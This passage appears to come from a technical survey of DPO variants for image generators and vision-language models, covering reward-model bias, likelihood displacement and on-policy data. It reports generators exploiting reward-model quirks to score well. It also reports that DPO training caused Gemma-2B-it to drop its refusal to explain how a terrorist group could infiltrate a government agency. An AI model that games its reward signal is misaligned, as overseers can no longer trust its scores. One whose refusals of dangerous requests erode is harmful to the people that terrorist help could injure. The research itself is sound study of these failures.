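The experiment shows that DPO can learn preferences that depend on the user. How well it would serve real users is much less certain, because GPT-4.1-mini both inferred the simulated users' preferences from their attributes and judged whether the pictures respected them. Lei and colleagues checked samples of the labels and judgements against human annotators and found good agreement, but annotators agreeing that a profile sounds plausible doesn't confirm that a person of that age and religion would hold those views.

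### When one score labels the pairs and grades the result

Much of the work on image generators has the same circularity. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often let an automatic reward model choose the preferred image and then use a similar model to measure success. A generator trained this way is almost certain to score well, even if it has learned only the reward model's quirks.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, examined this for inpainting, in which a model fills a missing region of a picture. For each picture they generated 16 fillings, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained with DPO on these pairs. They repeated this with nine reward models and graded every outcome with all nine, using GPT-4 as an outside judge. The results below are for the inpainting model BrushNet, and "combined ranking" means that the pairs were chosen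 by average rank over all nine reward models.

| Source of the labels | HPSv2 score | PickScore | GPT-4 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.51 | 22.13 | 79.4 |
| Random labels | 27.50 | 22.13 | 79.2 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 82.7 |
| Combined ranking | 27.80 | 22.23 | 82.2 |

The first inpainting model gets its highest HPSv2 score when its training data come from HPSv2, and data from PickScore make that score worse. Training with PickScore data gives the best results when the outputs are scored by PickScore, and also when they are rated by GPT-4. For a second inpainting model, FLUX.1 Fill, GPT-4's ratings are highest after training with HPSv2 data.

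Shen and colleagues attribute this to biases in the reward models. HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid and detailed images, while PickScore tends to give them to dimmer, plainer ones. Training with HPSv2 makes BrushNet's images garish because they are already vivid, but it improves FLUX.1 Fill's images, which are plainer. The same reward model can therefore improve one generator and make another worse.

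Grading with a different reward model is not a sufficient safeguard. As Shen and colleagues added candidates and training examples chosen by HPSv2, the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all tended to improve, while GPT-4's scores fell markedly in the later stages. The automatic scorers evidently share some biases. Several were trained on similar collections of human choices, and many are built on CLIP.

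PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which also supplied the labels for Diffusion-DPO, LPO and Poly-DPO, so a higher PickScore is weak evidence for any of them. The GenEval gains are stronger evidence, because GenEval checks for particular objects and none of these methods used it to choose pairs. ToPO's blind study is even stronger evidence of general quality, although it had only 16 participants.

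Combining the nine rankings worked well for both inpainting models because HPSv2 and PickScore have opposite biases that partly cancel. However, averaging can't remove a bias that all nine rankings share, and GPT-4 may have its own biases. Shen and colleagues therefore also asked 30 volunteers to compare images without knowing which model had made them, and the volunteers favoured the models trained on the combined ranking.

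## When the margin grows and the preferred output gets worse

DPO can make the preferred output less likely even when the label is correct, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With beta at 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the preferred output and −3 for the rejected one give a margin of 0.5, and so do log-ratios of −1 and −6. In the second case, however, the model is only 37% as likely as before training to produce the preferred output.

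The second case is an example of likelihood displacement. Probabilities add up to one, so other outputs must have gained the probability that these two lost, and the training pair doesn't show whether those outputs are any good.

### Two explanations from text

Displacement can occur because both parts of a DPO update act on the same weights. The part that lowers the likelihood of the rejected output can undo the effect of the part that raises the likelihood of the preferred one.

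One explanation is that the two answers in a pair are too similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main findings, which come from Noam Razin and others. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In another case, the small chat model Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but DPO training could make it comply by moving probability away from refusals. Roughly, training pushes whatever two similar answers share both up and down, so those effects cancel, and what remains may raise the probability of a third answer more than that of the preferred one.

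Razin and others found that leaving out pairs whose two answers are most similar in the model's internal representations can work better than adding a supervised loss. Chen and colleagues object that such pairs may still contain useful information. They try small random changes to the weights, check which ones make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update.

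The other explanation is the squeezing effect, which Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described. Suppose a model chooses between three one-word answers, with probabilities of 90% for A, 9% for B and 1% for C. It is then trained for one gradient step, of size 1 on the scores behind these probabilities, chosen only to lower the log-probability of C. C falls to 0.2% and A rises to 95.6%, but B falls to 4.3%, so if B was the preferred answer, it has lost about half its probability. This happens because the step raises the scores of A and B in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's score rises much more than B's.

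For one-word answers, DPO's push towards B would outweigh this. But when answers are longer, the preferred and rejected ones soon diverge. After that, training lowers the probability of the rejected answer's words in contexts that never occur in the preferred answer, so nothing there directly offsets the squeeze, and the effect can spread to similar contexts.

### Losses that resist displacement

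In text models, changing how the derivation measures distance from the reference model can reduce displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with the average of some function $f(t)$ under the reference model, where $t$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Setting $f(t) = t\log t$ recovers KL. The loss for a general $f$ contains the slope $f'(t)$ where DPO has $\log t$.

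The function's slope must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, or the derivation fails. The function must also have its lowest point at $t \geq 1$ to resist displacement.

KL fails the second condition, because $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 0.37$. This matters because a preference dataset contains only a few answers to each prompt. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss follows from a penalty that covers only those answers. Under this penalty, if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best model gives every answer in the data, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its original probability.

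The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. Its slope is $(\log t)/t$, so a log-ratio of −1 counts as −2.7 and one of −3 counts as −60. A fall in the preferred answer's probability therefore reduces the margin more than in DPO. The rejected answer's probability also needs to fall much less. With beta at 0.1 and the preferred answer unchanged, a margin of 2 requires a log-ratio of about −2.2 on the rejected answer, compared with −20 in DPO. This probably explains much of the resistance, since a pair loses its influence on training before either answer's probability has changed much.

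Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' outputs with the starting model's. After one pass through the data, the DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons and the SquaredPO model 50.8%. After four passes, the DPO model won only 34.7% and the SquaredPO model 51.0%. SquaredPO thus prevented the decline that DPO showed with longer training, but it hardly improved on the starting model.

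Preferred answers still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. Among answers whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in every later pass with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. The second condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but Pipano and colleagues haven't proved that it is sufficient.

### mDPO's anchor

For vision-language models, Wang and colleagues report that the preferred answer often loses likelihood during DPO. Their remedy in mDPO is the anchor, an extra term that depends on the preferred answer alone:

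$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w) - \delta\big).$$

The anchor uses $\delta = 0$, which rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer at least as likely as the reference model does. In the opening example, the anchor adds 0.60 to the loss when the preferred log-ratio is +2 and 0.74 when it is −1, so the two cases no longer have the same total loss.

The anchor pushes the reward upward but doesn't guarantee that it will be positive, although Wang and colleagues say it does. The preferred answer can still lose probability if this lowers the other loss terms by more than it raises the anchor term. The anchor also keeps pushing the reward up once it is above zero, so it works much like a small amount of supervised training on the preferred answer.

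The image-pair loss can also cause displacement. A model can reduce this loss by making the answer less likely with both images, as long as the likelihood falls more with the damaged one. This may be why the anchor helped Bunny much more with the image-pair loss than without it, although that ablation measured answer quality, not likelihood.

Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse anchor on rejected answers, pushing their implicit rewards below zero. The MMHalBench score barely changed, from 2.96 to 2.98, while the share of faulty responses on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 29.3%. Adding an anchor on the damaged image raised that share to 34.7%.

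### CW-DPO and easy rejected answers

Cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO) weakens the push against the rejected answer instead of supporting the preferred one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues presented the method in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* at CVPR 2026. They attribute the squeezing effect to easy rejected answers, which the model would almost never write.

One argument is that answers that are already very unlikely can have a tiny loss but still a large gradient. This needs rephrasing for DPO, because its loss and gradient weight shrink together as the margin grows. The problem arises because DPO's margin measures change from the reference model. An answer that was very unlikely before training therefore starts with a margin of zero and the usual weight of 0.5, so DPO training pushes its probability even lower.

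CW-DPO has two stages. The first is supervised training on good answers, with an added penalty:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big).$$

When a bad answer's log-probability is above $-C$, the penalty is positive and pushes it down to $-C$. It then stops, so the method at least avoids pushing without limit. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which the penalty keeps bad answers likely enough that the model doesn't dismiss them too early.

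The second stage is DPO with a cooling weight $w_c$ on the rejected answer's log-ratio $\Delta_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - w_c\,\Delta_l)\big), \qquad w_c = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token. If the floor is −3 and $\tau$ is 1, a rejected answer averaging −1 gets a weight of 0.88, while one averaging −6 gets 0.05.

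With a weight of 0.05, the log-ratios −1 and −6 give a margin of −0.07 instead of 0.5, while +2 and −3 give 0.21. The model can now gain little by lowering the probability of the rejected answer, so it has to raise the probability of the preferred one.

Zhang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on image captions and averaged their results over five runs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human captions, while MMMU and MMBench test broader understanding of images. The last four rows come from the ablation.

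| Training | COCO captions, CIDEr | MMMU (%) | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Supervised | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |
| CW-DPO, constant cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
| CW-DPO, first stage only | 140.7 | 72.9 | 86.7 |
| CW-DPO, second stage only | 137.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
| CW-DPO, very easy rejected answers kept | 137.4 | 73.4 | 87.4 |

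CW-DPO did best on all three tests, but most of its gain on captions came from the first stage, which doesn't use DPO. In the ablation, dropping that stage lowered the CIDEr score by 5.0 points, while replacing the adaptive cooling weight with a constant lowered it by 1.1. This contradicts *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, which calls the cooling weight the primary driver of the gains.

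The last row supports the idea that easy rejected answers do harm, but the result is odd because the cooling weight should already have made those answers nearly irrelevant. The training data also complicate this explanation, because GPT-4o wrote the rejected captions by making small changes to the preferred ones. The problem with many pairs may instead be that they are too similar.

Plain DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the most likely token, compared with 50 to 60% for CW-DPO, which is direct evidence of squeezing. DPO also raised the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.12 to 0.25, while CW-DPO kept it at 0.08 to 0.10. These measurements show that DPO made the model overconfident, which can happen whether or not the preferred caption loses probability.

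### Diffusion-SDPO and the safe weight

Image generators have a similar problem. Suppose the trained model's denoising error differs from the reference model's by −0.0002 on the preferred image and +0.0001 on the rejected one. Differences of +0.0002 and +0.0005 would give the same Diffusion-DPO loss, although the trained model would then be worse than the reference model at denoising both images.

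Fu and colleagues observed this in Stable Diffusion 1.5. During 2,000 steps of Diffusion-DPO, both errors tended to rise while the margin widened. The generated pictures drifted towards oversaturated colours and distorted shapes.

Their method, Diffusion-SDPO, reduces the rejected image's influence whenever it would make the preferred image's error rise. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the model's weights. With learning rate $\eta$ and a weight $\lambda$ on the rejected image, a training step changes the model's weights by

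$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(g_w - \lambda g_l).$$

For a small step, the preferred image's error changes by the product of its gradient and the step:

$$g_w \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, this change can't be positive, and any $\lambda$ is safe. Otherwise the preferred error doesn't rise as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}.$$

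DPO's usual weight multiplies both gradients equally, so it changes the size of the step but not this limit.

For example, if $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the squared length of $g_w$ is 1 and the dot product of the two gradients is 2, so $\lambda$ must not exceed 0.5. The table gives all changes in units of $\eta$.

| Weight on rejected image | Change in preferred error | Change in rejected error | Change in the gap |
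|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

At a weight of 1, as in ordinary DPO, the errors on the preferred and rejected images both rise and the gap between them widens, as happens in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A weight of 0.25 lowers both errors, but it lowers the rejected image's error more, so the gap shrinks. Protecting the preferred image can therefore reduce its contrast with the rejected one.

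The same algebra applies to text, with log-likelihoods in place of errors. The gradients of similar answers tend to point the same way, which makes $g_w \cdot g_l$ large and helps explain why similar pairs cause displacement.

Computing the limit exactly requires separate gradients for the two images over all the model's weights. This raised the time for a training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues therefore use gradients with respect to the network's output, which are just the differences between the predicted and the true noise. With $e_w$ and $e_l$ for these differences, the weight is

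$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|e_w\|^2}{e_w \cdot e_l},$$

capped at 1. If $e_w \cdot e_l$ is zero or negative, the weight is 1. Training steps take 184 seconds with this shortcut.

The shortcut ignores how each output depends on the network's weights, which differs between the two images. The constant $\mu$ compensates for this, and Fu and colleagues tuned it to 0.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for SDXL. Their guarantee applies only to the exact limit and small steps. With the shortcut, the two outputs could appear not to conflict when their gradients do, and the preferred error would then rise. However, the two versions scored almost the same on PickScore, 21.74 for the shortcut and 21.76 for the exact method. A fixed weight scored 21.58 and plain Diffusion-DPO 21.31, so nearly two thirds of the gain came from giving the rejected image less influence.

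Diffusion-SDPO beat Diffusion-DPO in 67.9% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 55.1% on SDXL, averaged over five automatic scores. Fu and colleagues also tested Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that both generates and edits images. Plain DPO left its scores almost unchanged. The safe weight raised its score for long prompts on DPG-Bench from 83.7 to 84.8 and its editing score on ImgEdit from 4.00 to 4.11, while its GenEval score stayed at 0.89.

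The most dramatic result was on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Diffusion-DPO cut its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23. At a hundredth of that rate, the score stayed at 0.66. With the safe weight, training at the higher rate raised the score to 0.71. Fu and colleagues report no rates in between, so plain DPO might work at an intermediate rate. The safe weight was typically around 0.1, which makes the method close to supervised training on the preferred images, but they didn't include supervised training in this comparison.

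### Linear-DPO and the fading weight

Li and colleagues see a different problem in DPO's sigmoid weight, which fades as soon as the model ranks a pair correctly. In their view, this suits language because training can stop once the model clearly separates two answers. Learning to denoise is a regression task, in which the model predicts continuous values and improves through many small corrections. The fading weight would end these corrections too early.

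Linear-DPO multiplies the difference between the two images' squared errors by a new weight. For a margin $m$, the weight is $0.5 - 0.2m$, kept between 0.01 and 1.

| Margin | Sigmoid weight | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The linear weight is smaller than the sigmoid weight at margins between about 1.8 and 4.6. Its minimum keeps the updates larger only above that range, so the linear weight is not generally more persistent.

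Much of the lasting signal probably comes from two other changes. First, Li and colleagues set the constant $B$ to 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while their example for existing methods uses 2,500. An improvement of 0.001 in the difference in errors cuts the sigmoid weight to 0.08 with the larger constant, while the linear weight is still 0.45 with the smaller one. Second, their reference model slowly follows the trained one, which keeps margins small.

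In a more direct comparison, with several alternative curves rescaled to a similar range, the linear one reached the highest PickScore. Raising the minimum weight too far made the results worse.

Linear-DPO's gains were largest on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the change in average PickScore from the untrained model on Pick-a-Pic prompts. Each paper measured its own baselines.

| Training | SD 1.5, Fu and colleagues | SD 1.5, Li and colleagues | SDXL, Fu and colleagues | SDXL, Li and colleagues |
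|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | +0.55 | +0.62 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | +0.36 | +0.44 | +0.09 | +0.42 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | +0.70 | – | +0.15 | – |
| Linear-DPO | – | +1.02 | – | +0.54 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised training beat plain Diffusion-DPO in both papers. It also came close to Diffusion-SDPO, as expected, since Diffusion-SDPO relies mainly on the preferred images when $\mu$ is 0.9. On SDXL, supervised training made the model worse, probably because many of the preferred images came from weaker generators. The rejected images are more useful there, because they show which differences people care about.

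On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Linear-DPO reached an average HPSv3 score of 13.62, compared with 12.84 for Diffusion-DPO on the same prompts. Across 2,532 prompts, Linear-DPO beat Diffusion-DPO 64.3% of the time by HPSv3, but that score comes from the same project as the training pairs. It won 56.7% of the time by PickScore and 50.2% by CLIP score.

### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

Fu and colleagues want to push less hard against the rejected image, while Li and colleagues want training to keep pushing for longer. A method could do both, because the safe weight changes the direction of a step and the linear weight changes its size.

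The two problems can occur in the same run. The average pair may lose its influence early, while pairs with conflicting gradients keep raising the preferred error. The learning rate affects which problem is more visible. On FLUX.1-dev, plain DPO wrecked the model at one learning rate and barely changed it at another.

The evidence for harmful directions is stronger than the evidence for early fading, because Fu and colleagues measured the rising errors and reversed them by changing the direction. Li and colleagues infer early fading mainly from the shape of the weight and from how quickly the model learns to rank the pairs. Linear-DPO's better scores are consistent with early fading, but the smaller constant and the moving reference could also explain them.

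If the gradients conflict, a longer-lasting weight should make displacement worse because it keeps applying harmful steps. Li and colleagues cite Diffusion-SDPO but don't compare Linear-DPO with it. Tracking the preferred image's error during Linear-DPO training, with and without the safe weight, would show whether the two remedies work better together.

### Why likelihood and denoising error mean different things

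A drop in likelihood is measured for one exact wording. If "two dogs" loses probability to "there are two dogs", nothing is wrong, but if the probability goes to "three dogs", the model has become less accurate. It is hard to tell which has happened from the size of the drop. A log-ratio of −1 over a 100-token answer makes each token only about 1% less likely on average. The sentences can remain fluent even when their meaning has changed.

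A higher denoising error is also sometimes harmless. When several images could have produced the same noisy image, the network predicts an average over them. If training moves this average away from an ugly preferred image and towards better ones, the error on the preferred image rises while the output improves. This is plausible when SDXL trains on images from older generators. The error can also rise without the image's likelihood falling, because the ELBO is only a lower bound.

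But the error can also rise because the network has become worse at removing noise in general. A higher error on one training image need not bring a lower error on another, so the model can get worse on all of them at once. Generating an image applies the same network dozens of times, each time to the result of the previous step, so small faults can accumulate into the garish colours and distortions that Fu and colleagues saw.

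In their longer runs with plain Diffusion-DPO, the error on preferred images never fell, yet PickScore and HPSv2 rose at first and only later levelled off or declined. A rising error is therefore a reason to inspect the generated images, but not a reliable sign that they have already become worse.

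## Where the pairs come from and how far the model can move

The outputs in a preference dataset often come from a source other than the model being trained. Pairs are on-policy if that model is likely to produce the outputs, and off-policy otherwise. In the original DPO recipe, both answers come from the reference model, so they are on-policy. An annotator's correction or a picture from another generator may be off-policy.

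DPO's ideal model is a reweighted version of the reference model, as Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. A rare answer therefore needs a very large factor to become common. Suppose the reference model writes the correct answer one time in a million, and that answer's reward is 1 higher than every other answer's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 relative to the other answers, and the ideal model writes the correct answer 2% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the model writes it almost every time.

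### The case against off-policy answers

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, the paper that introduced on-policy alignment (OPA-DPO). Their argument runs as follows:

1. DPO has the same best model as RLHF, so it inherits the KL penalty.
2. If the trained model gives an answer some probability while the answer's reference probability approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit.
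3. No reward can outweigh an infinite penalty, so the best model never writes an answer that the reference model could not have written.
4. Answers corrected by experts have a reference probability close to zero.
5. DPO therefore can't teach a model those answers.

The second step describes a limit that language models never reach, because the softmax function gives every token, and so every answer, a probability above zero. The penalty is therefore finite and grows only with the logarithm of how rare the answer was. In the table, a prompt has two possible answers, a bad one and a good one that starts out rare. Training makes them equally likely, with beta set to 0.1.

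| Reference probability of the good answer | KL penalty times beta | DPO margin | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 in a million | 0.62 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| $10^{-100}$ | 11 | 23 | $10^{-10}$ |

The margin is also the reward advantage that would make this split the best one. At $10^{-20}$, people would have to prefer the good answer 99% of the time, which is realistic when one answer is correct and the other is hallucinated. At $10^{-100}$, nearly ten billion people would have to prefer it for every one who didn't, so in that case the conclusion holds in practice.

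The fourth step is also doubtful. A 100-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ even if the model gives each token a 50% chance, so a tiny probability doesn't show that an answer is off-policy. The average probability per token is a better guide. By that measure, a correction that changes "three dogs" to "two dogs" and leaves the rest of the paragraph alone may be quite close to what the model would have written.

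Yang and colleagues make a better argument about the gradient. DPO measures how much an answer's probability has risen, so the gradient can fade while the answer is still rare. If the preferred answer's probability rises from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$ and the rejected answer's stays the same, the margin grows by 2.3 and the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.09, yet the model will still practically never write the preferred answer. This obstacle is real, although Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a single training step can cause it is unlikely to hold at their learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

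A low probability under the reference model slows the learning of an answer, sometimes to a standstill, but does not rule it out. Zhang and colleagues, in *P²-DPO*, call it "mathematically impossible" to learn answers that the reference model would never generate, because such an answer would have an infinite implicit reward, which removes the gradient. But the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the implicit reward starts at zero and the pair gets the usual weight of 0.5.

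The choice of answers in the pairs matters in practice because real datasets have only a few answers per prompt and training stops early. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note that, in theory, the ideal optimum can be the same however often each answer appears in the data, provided that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and every possible answer appears sometimes.

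Yang and colleagues also measured DPO's effect on 200 heavily corrected answers. The answers' average log-probability per token barely changed after DPO alone, but rose clearly with OPA-DPO, which starts with supervised training. Most of that movement came from the supervised stage. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.276 after supervised training and 0.371 after the DPO stage that followed. With these settings, the DPO stage moved the model only 0.025 from its own starting point, compared with 0.039 for DPO alone, even though the corrections had become on-policy.

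### Three sources of pairs for vision-language models

Yang and colleagues divide existing methods by where their answers come from. POVID and HALVA use a correct answer as the preferred one and insert errors into it to make the rejected one. The model might never have made those errors, so learning to avoid them may do little about the errors it does make. RLHF-V and HA-DPO have people or GPT-4 correct the model's answers, so the rejected answer is on-policy but the preferred one may not be. In RLAIF-V, the model writes both answers and another model ranks them, so both are on-policy but may contain the same hallucination.

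The table compares versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with several of these methods. The HALVA figures come from the HALVA paper, and Yang and colleagues tested the other models.

| Training | Source of the pairs | Examples | AMBER, faulty responses (%) | Object HalBench, faulty responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 34.7 | 55.7 |
| POVID | Injected errors | 17,000 | 34.3 | 50.7 |
| HALVA | Injected errors | 21,500 | 32.2 | 41.4 |
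| HA-DPO | Expert corrections | 6,000 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| RLAIF-V | Own answers, ranked | 16,000 | 16.2 | 16.0 |

RLAIF-V performs far better than the other methods, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to its on-policy answers. But the methods also differ in their images, judges and training settings. The wording of POVID's pairs also reveals which answer is preferred.

Training on expert corrections worked much better in HSA-DPO, which cut the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's rate of faulty responses on AMBER from 31.8% to 13.4%. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that DPO can't learn from corrections. The model may have learned mostly from the rejected answers, which it had written itself.

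### Supervised training before DPO

OPA-DPO keeps the expert corrections but first makes them more likely:

1. The model answers questions about 4,800 images.
2. GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised training on the corrected answers, and on good answers already in the dataset, produces a new model.
4. That model becomes both the starting point and the reference for DPO, with the original answers as the rejected outputs.

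The DPO stage also includes an image-pair term and anchors like those of mDPO. It gives more weight to the sentences that GPT-4V corrected. The table shows the share of faulty responses for each stage.

| Training | 7B, AMBER (%) | 7B, Object HalBench (%) | 13B, AMBER (%) | 13B, Object HalBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Supervised stage only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
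| DPO stage only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Both | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

Supervised training followed by DPO clearly beat either stage alone, but it is less clear whether supervised training made DPO more effective. On AMBER, DPO cut the smaller model's rate by 12.1 points without supervised training and 11.6 points after it, so the two effects were roughly additive. In the larger model, DPO cut the rate by 4.3 points without supervised training and 8.6 points after it, which supports the idea that the first stage helps the second. On Object HalBench, DPO removed fewer points after supervised training in both models, although there were fewer errors left to remove.

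OPA-DPO beat RLAIF-V on both tests with less than a third of the examples. The 13.26% reduction reported in its abstract is the 4.6-point gap on AMBER divided by the untrained model's rate. RLAIF-V still had the better MMHalBench score, 3.00 against 2.83. OPA-DPO also reduced the share of objects in AMBER's pictures that the smaller model described, from 51.6% to 47.9%, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to leave out uncertain details.

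### Newer on-policy methods

Yu and colleagues use only the model's own answers but try to keep errors out of the preferred ones. They train a classifier to judge whether an answer contains any hallucination, using the correct answer as a guide. The model generates several answers to each question. The answer least likely to contain a hallucination becomes the preferred output if the classifier passes it, and the answer most likely to contain one becomes the rejected output. After each round of DPO, the updated model generates new answers. Pairs with a margin near zero get the most weight, because the model does not yet clearly separate the two answers.

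The method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate by 50.8% on MMHalBench and by an average of 79.5% on Object HalBench. It discards a question if all or none of the answers contain hallucinations, so it can't directly correct an error that the model makes every time.

Yu and colleagues also argue that a model's most common hallucination stays dominant after off-policy training. Their proof covers one training step and shows that the favoured wrong word keeps its lead over every correct word except the one in the training answer. For example, if the model favours "three dogs" and the training answer is "two dogs", the proof shows that "three dogs" stays ahead of other correct answers such as "a pair of dogs", but "two dogs" can still overtake it.

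The squeezing effect is a better reason to use on-policy rejected answers. Lowering the probability of an answer the model would hardly ever write mostly raises the probability of its most likely answer, which may be the hallucination. An on-policy rejected answer is more likely to contain that hallucination, so training lowers the hallucination's probability directly.

Zhang and colleagues call the pairs in *P²-DPO* on-policy by definition, because the model generates both answers. However, it generates some of the preferred answers with an enlarged detail added to the input, and others by exaggerating the difference between its word scores for a clean image and a noisy one. An answer that is likely under these conditions may be less likely when the model is given only the ordinary image and question. *P²-DPO* partly deals with this by discarding pairs if either answer is too improbable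 or if the gap between their log-probabilities is outside a set range.

### Letting the model move further on hard pairs

*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) adjusts beta to the difficulty of each pair. It measures how much better the preferred answer matches the picture than the rejected one, using CLIP, and how much more probable it is under LLaVA-1.5-7B. A small or negative difference marks a hard pair. The second measure is closely related to the on-policy question, since it is low when LLaVA is more likely to generate the rejected answer.

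In their setup, beta ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest. The size of a pair's gradient depends on $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is beta times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. This factor starts at 0.1 for the hardest pairs and 0.2 for the easiest, but once the difference exceeds 4.4, it is larger for the hardest pairs. At a difference of 10, it is 0.024 for the hardest pairs and 0.007 for the easiest. Easy pairs therefore have more influence at first but lose it sooner, so hard pairs can move the model further.

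Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on 180,000 pairs, mostly to reduce hallucinations. GQA tests general questions about images.

| Training | AMBER, faulty responses (%) | Object HalBench, faulty responses (%) | GQA, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 41.3 | 59.6 |
| DPO | 59.0 | 34.3 | 55.0 |
| DA-DPO | 51.8 | 28.0 | 59.2 |

DA-DPO hallucinated less and kept nearly all of the model's general ability. It also had a higher beta on average, about 0.3 instead of 0.2, which holds the whole model closer to the reference. Running plain DPO with beta at 0.3 would show how much of the benefit comes from the higher beta.

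The evidence that models learn more from hard pairs is weak. Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on four groups of pairs, sorted by difficulty. With LLaVA's measure of difficulty, training on the hardest group produced the highest rate of faulty responses on AMBER, 35.4%, while the second-easiest group produced the lowest, 30.5%. They suspect that the hardest group contains wrong labels. Removing the easiest 10, 25 or 50% of pairs from ordinary DPO training brought no consistent improvement either.

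### Images from other generators

Preference pairs for image generators are usually off-policy. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used in most of the experiments on Stable Diffusion, comes from a web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pick-a-Pic*. Users typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

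*FestDPO* (2026) reports that the second version has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt. The winning image stayed on screen, so an image that won five rounds in a row is the preferred output in five pairs.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 made none of these images. The mixture of sources can also affect what a model learns from the labels. Users usually preferred Dreamlike to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3. A model can therefore fit some of the preferences by copying the general look of the better generator or setting, which helps Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not necessarily the stronger SDXL.

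In *SUDO*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a method that creates its own preference pairs without generating any images. The preferred image is one that a Pick-a-Pic user chose, and the rejected one is a random image from the same training set, usually from a different prompt. The method thus needs no rejected images from human comparisons, but in these experiments it still benefits from people having chosen the preferred images. The loss is half Diffusion-DPO and half ordinary denoising error on the preferred image.

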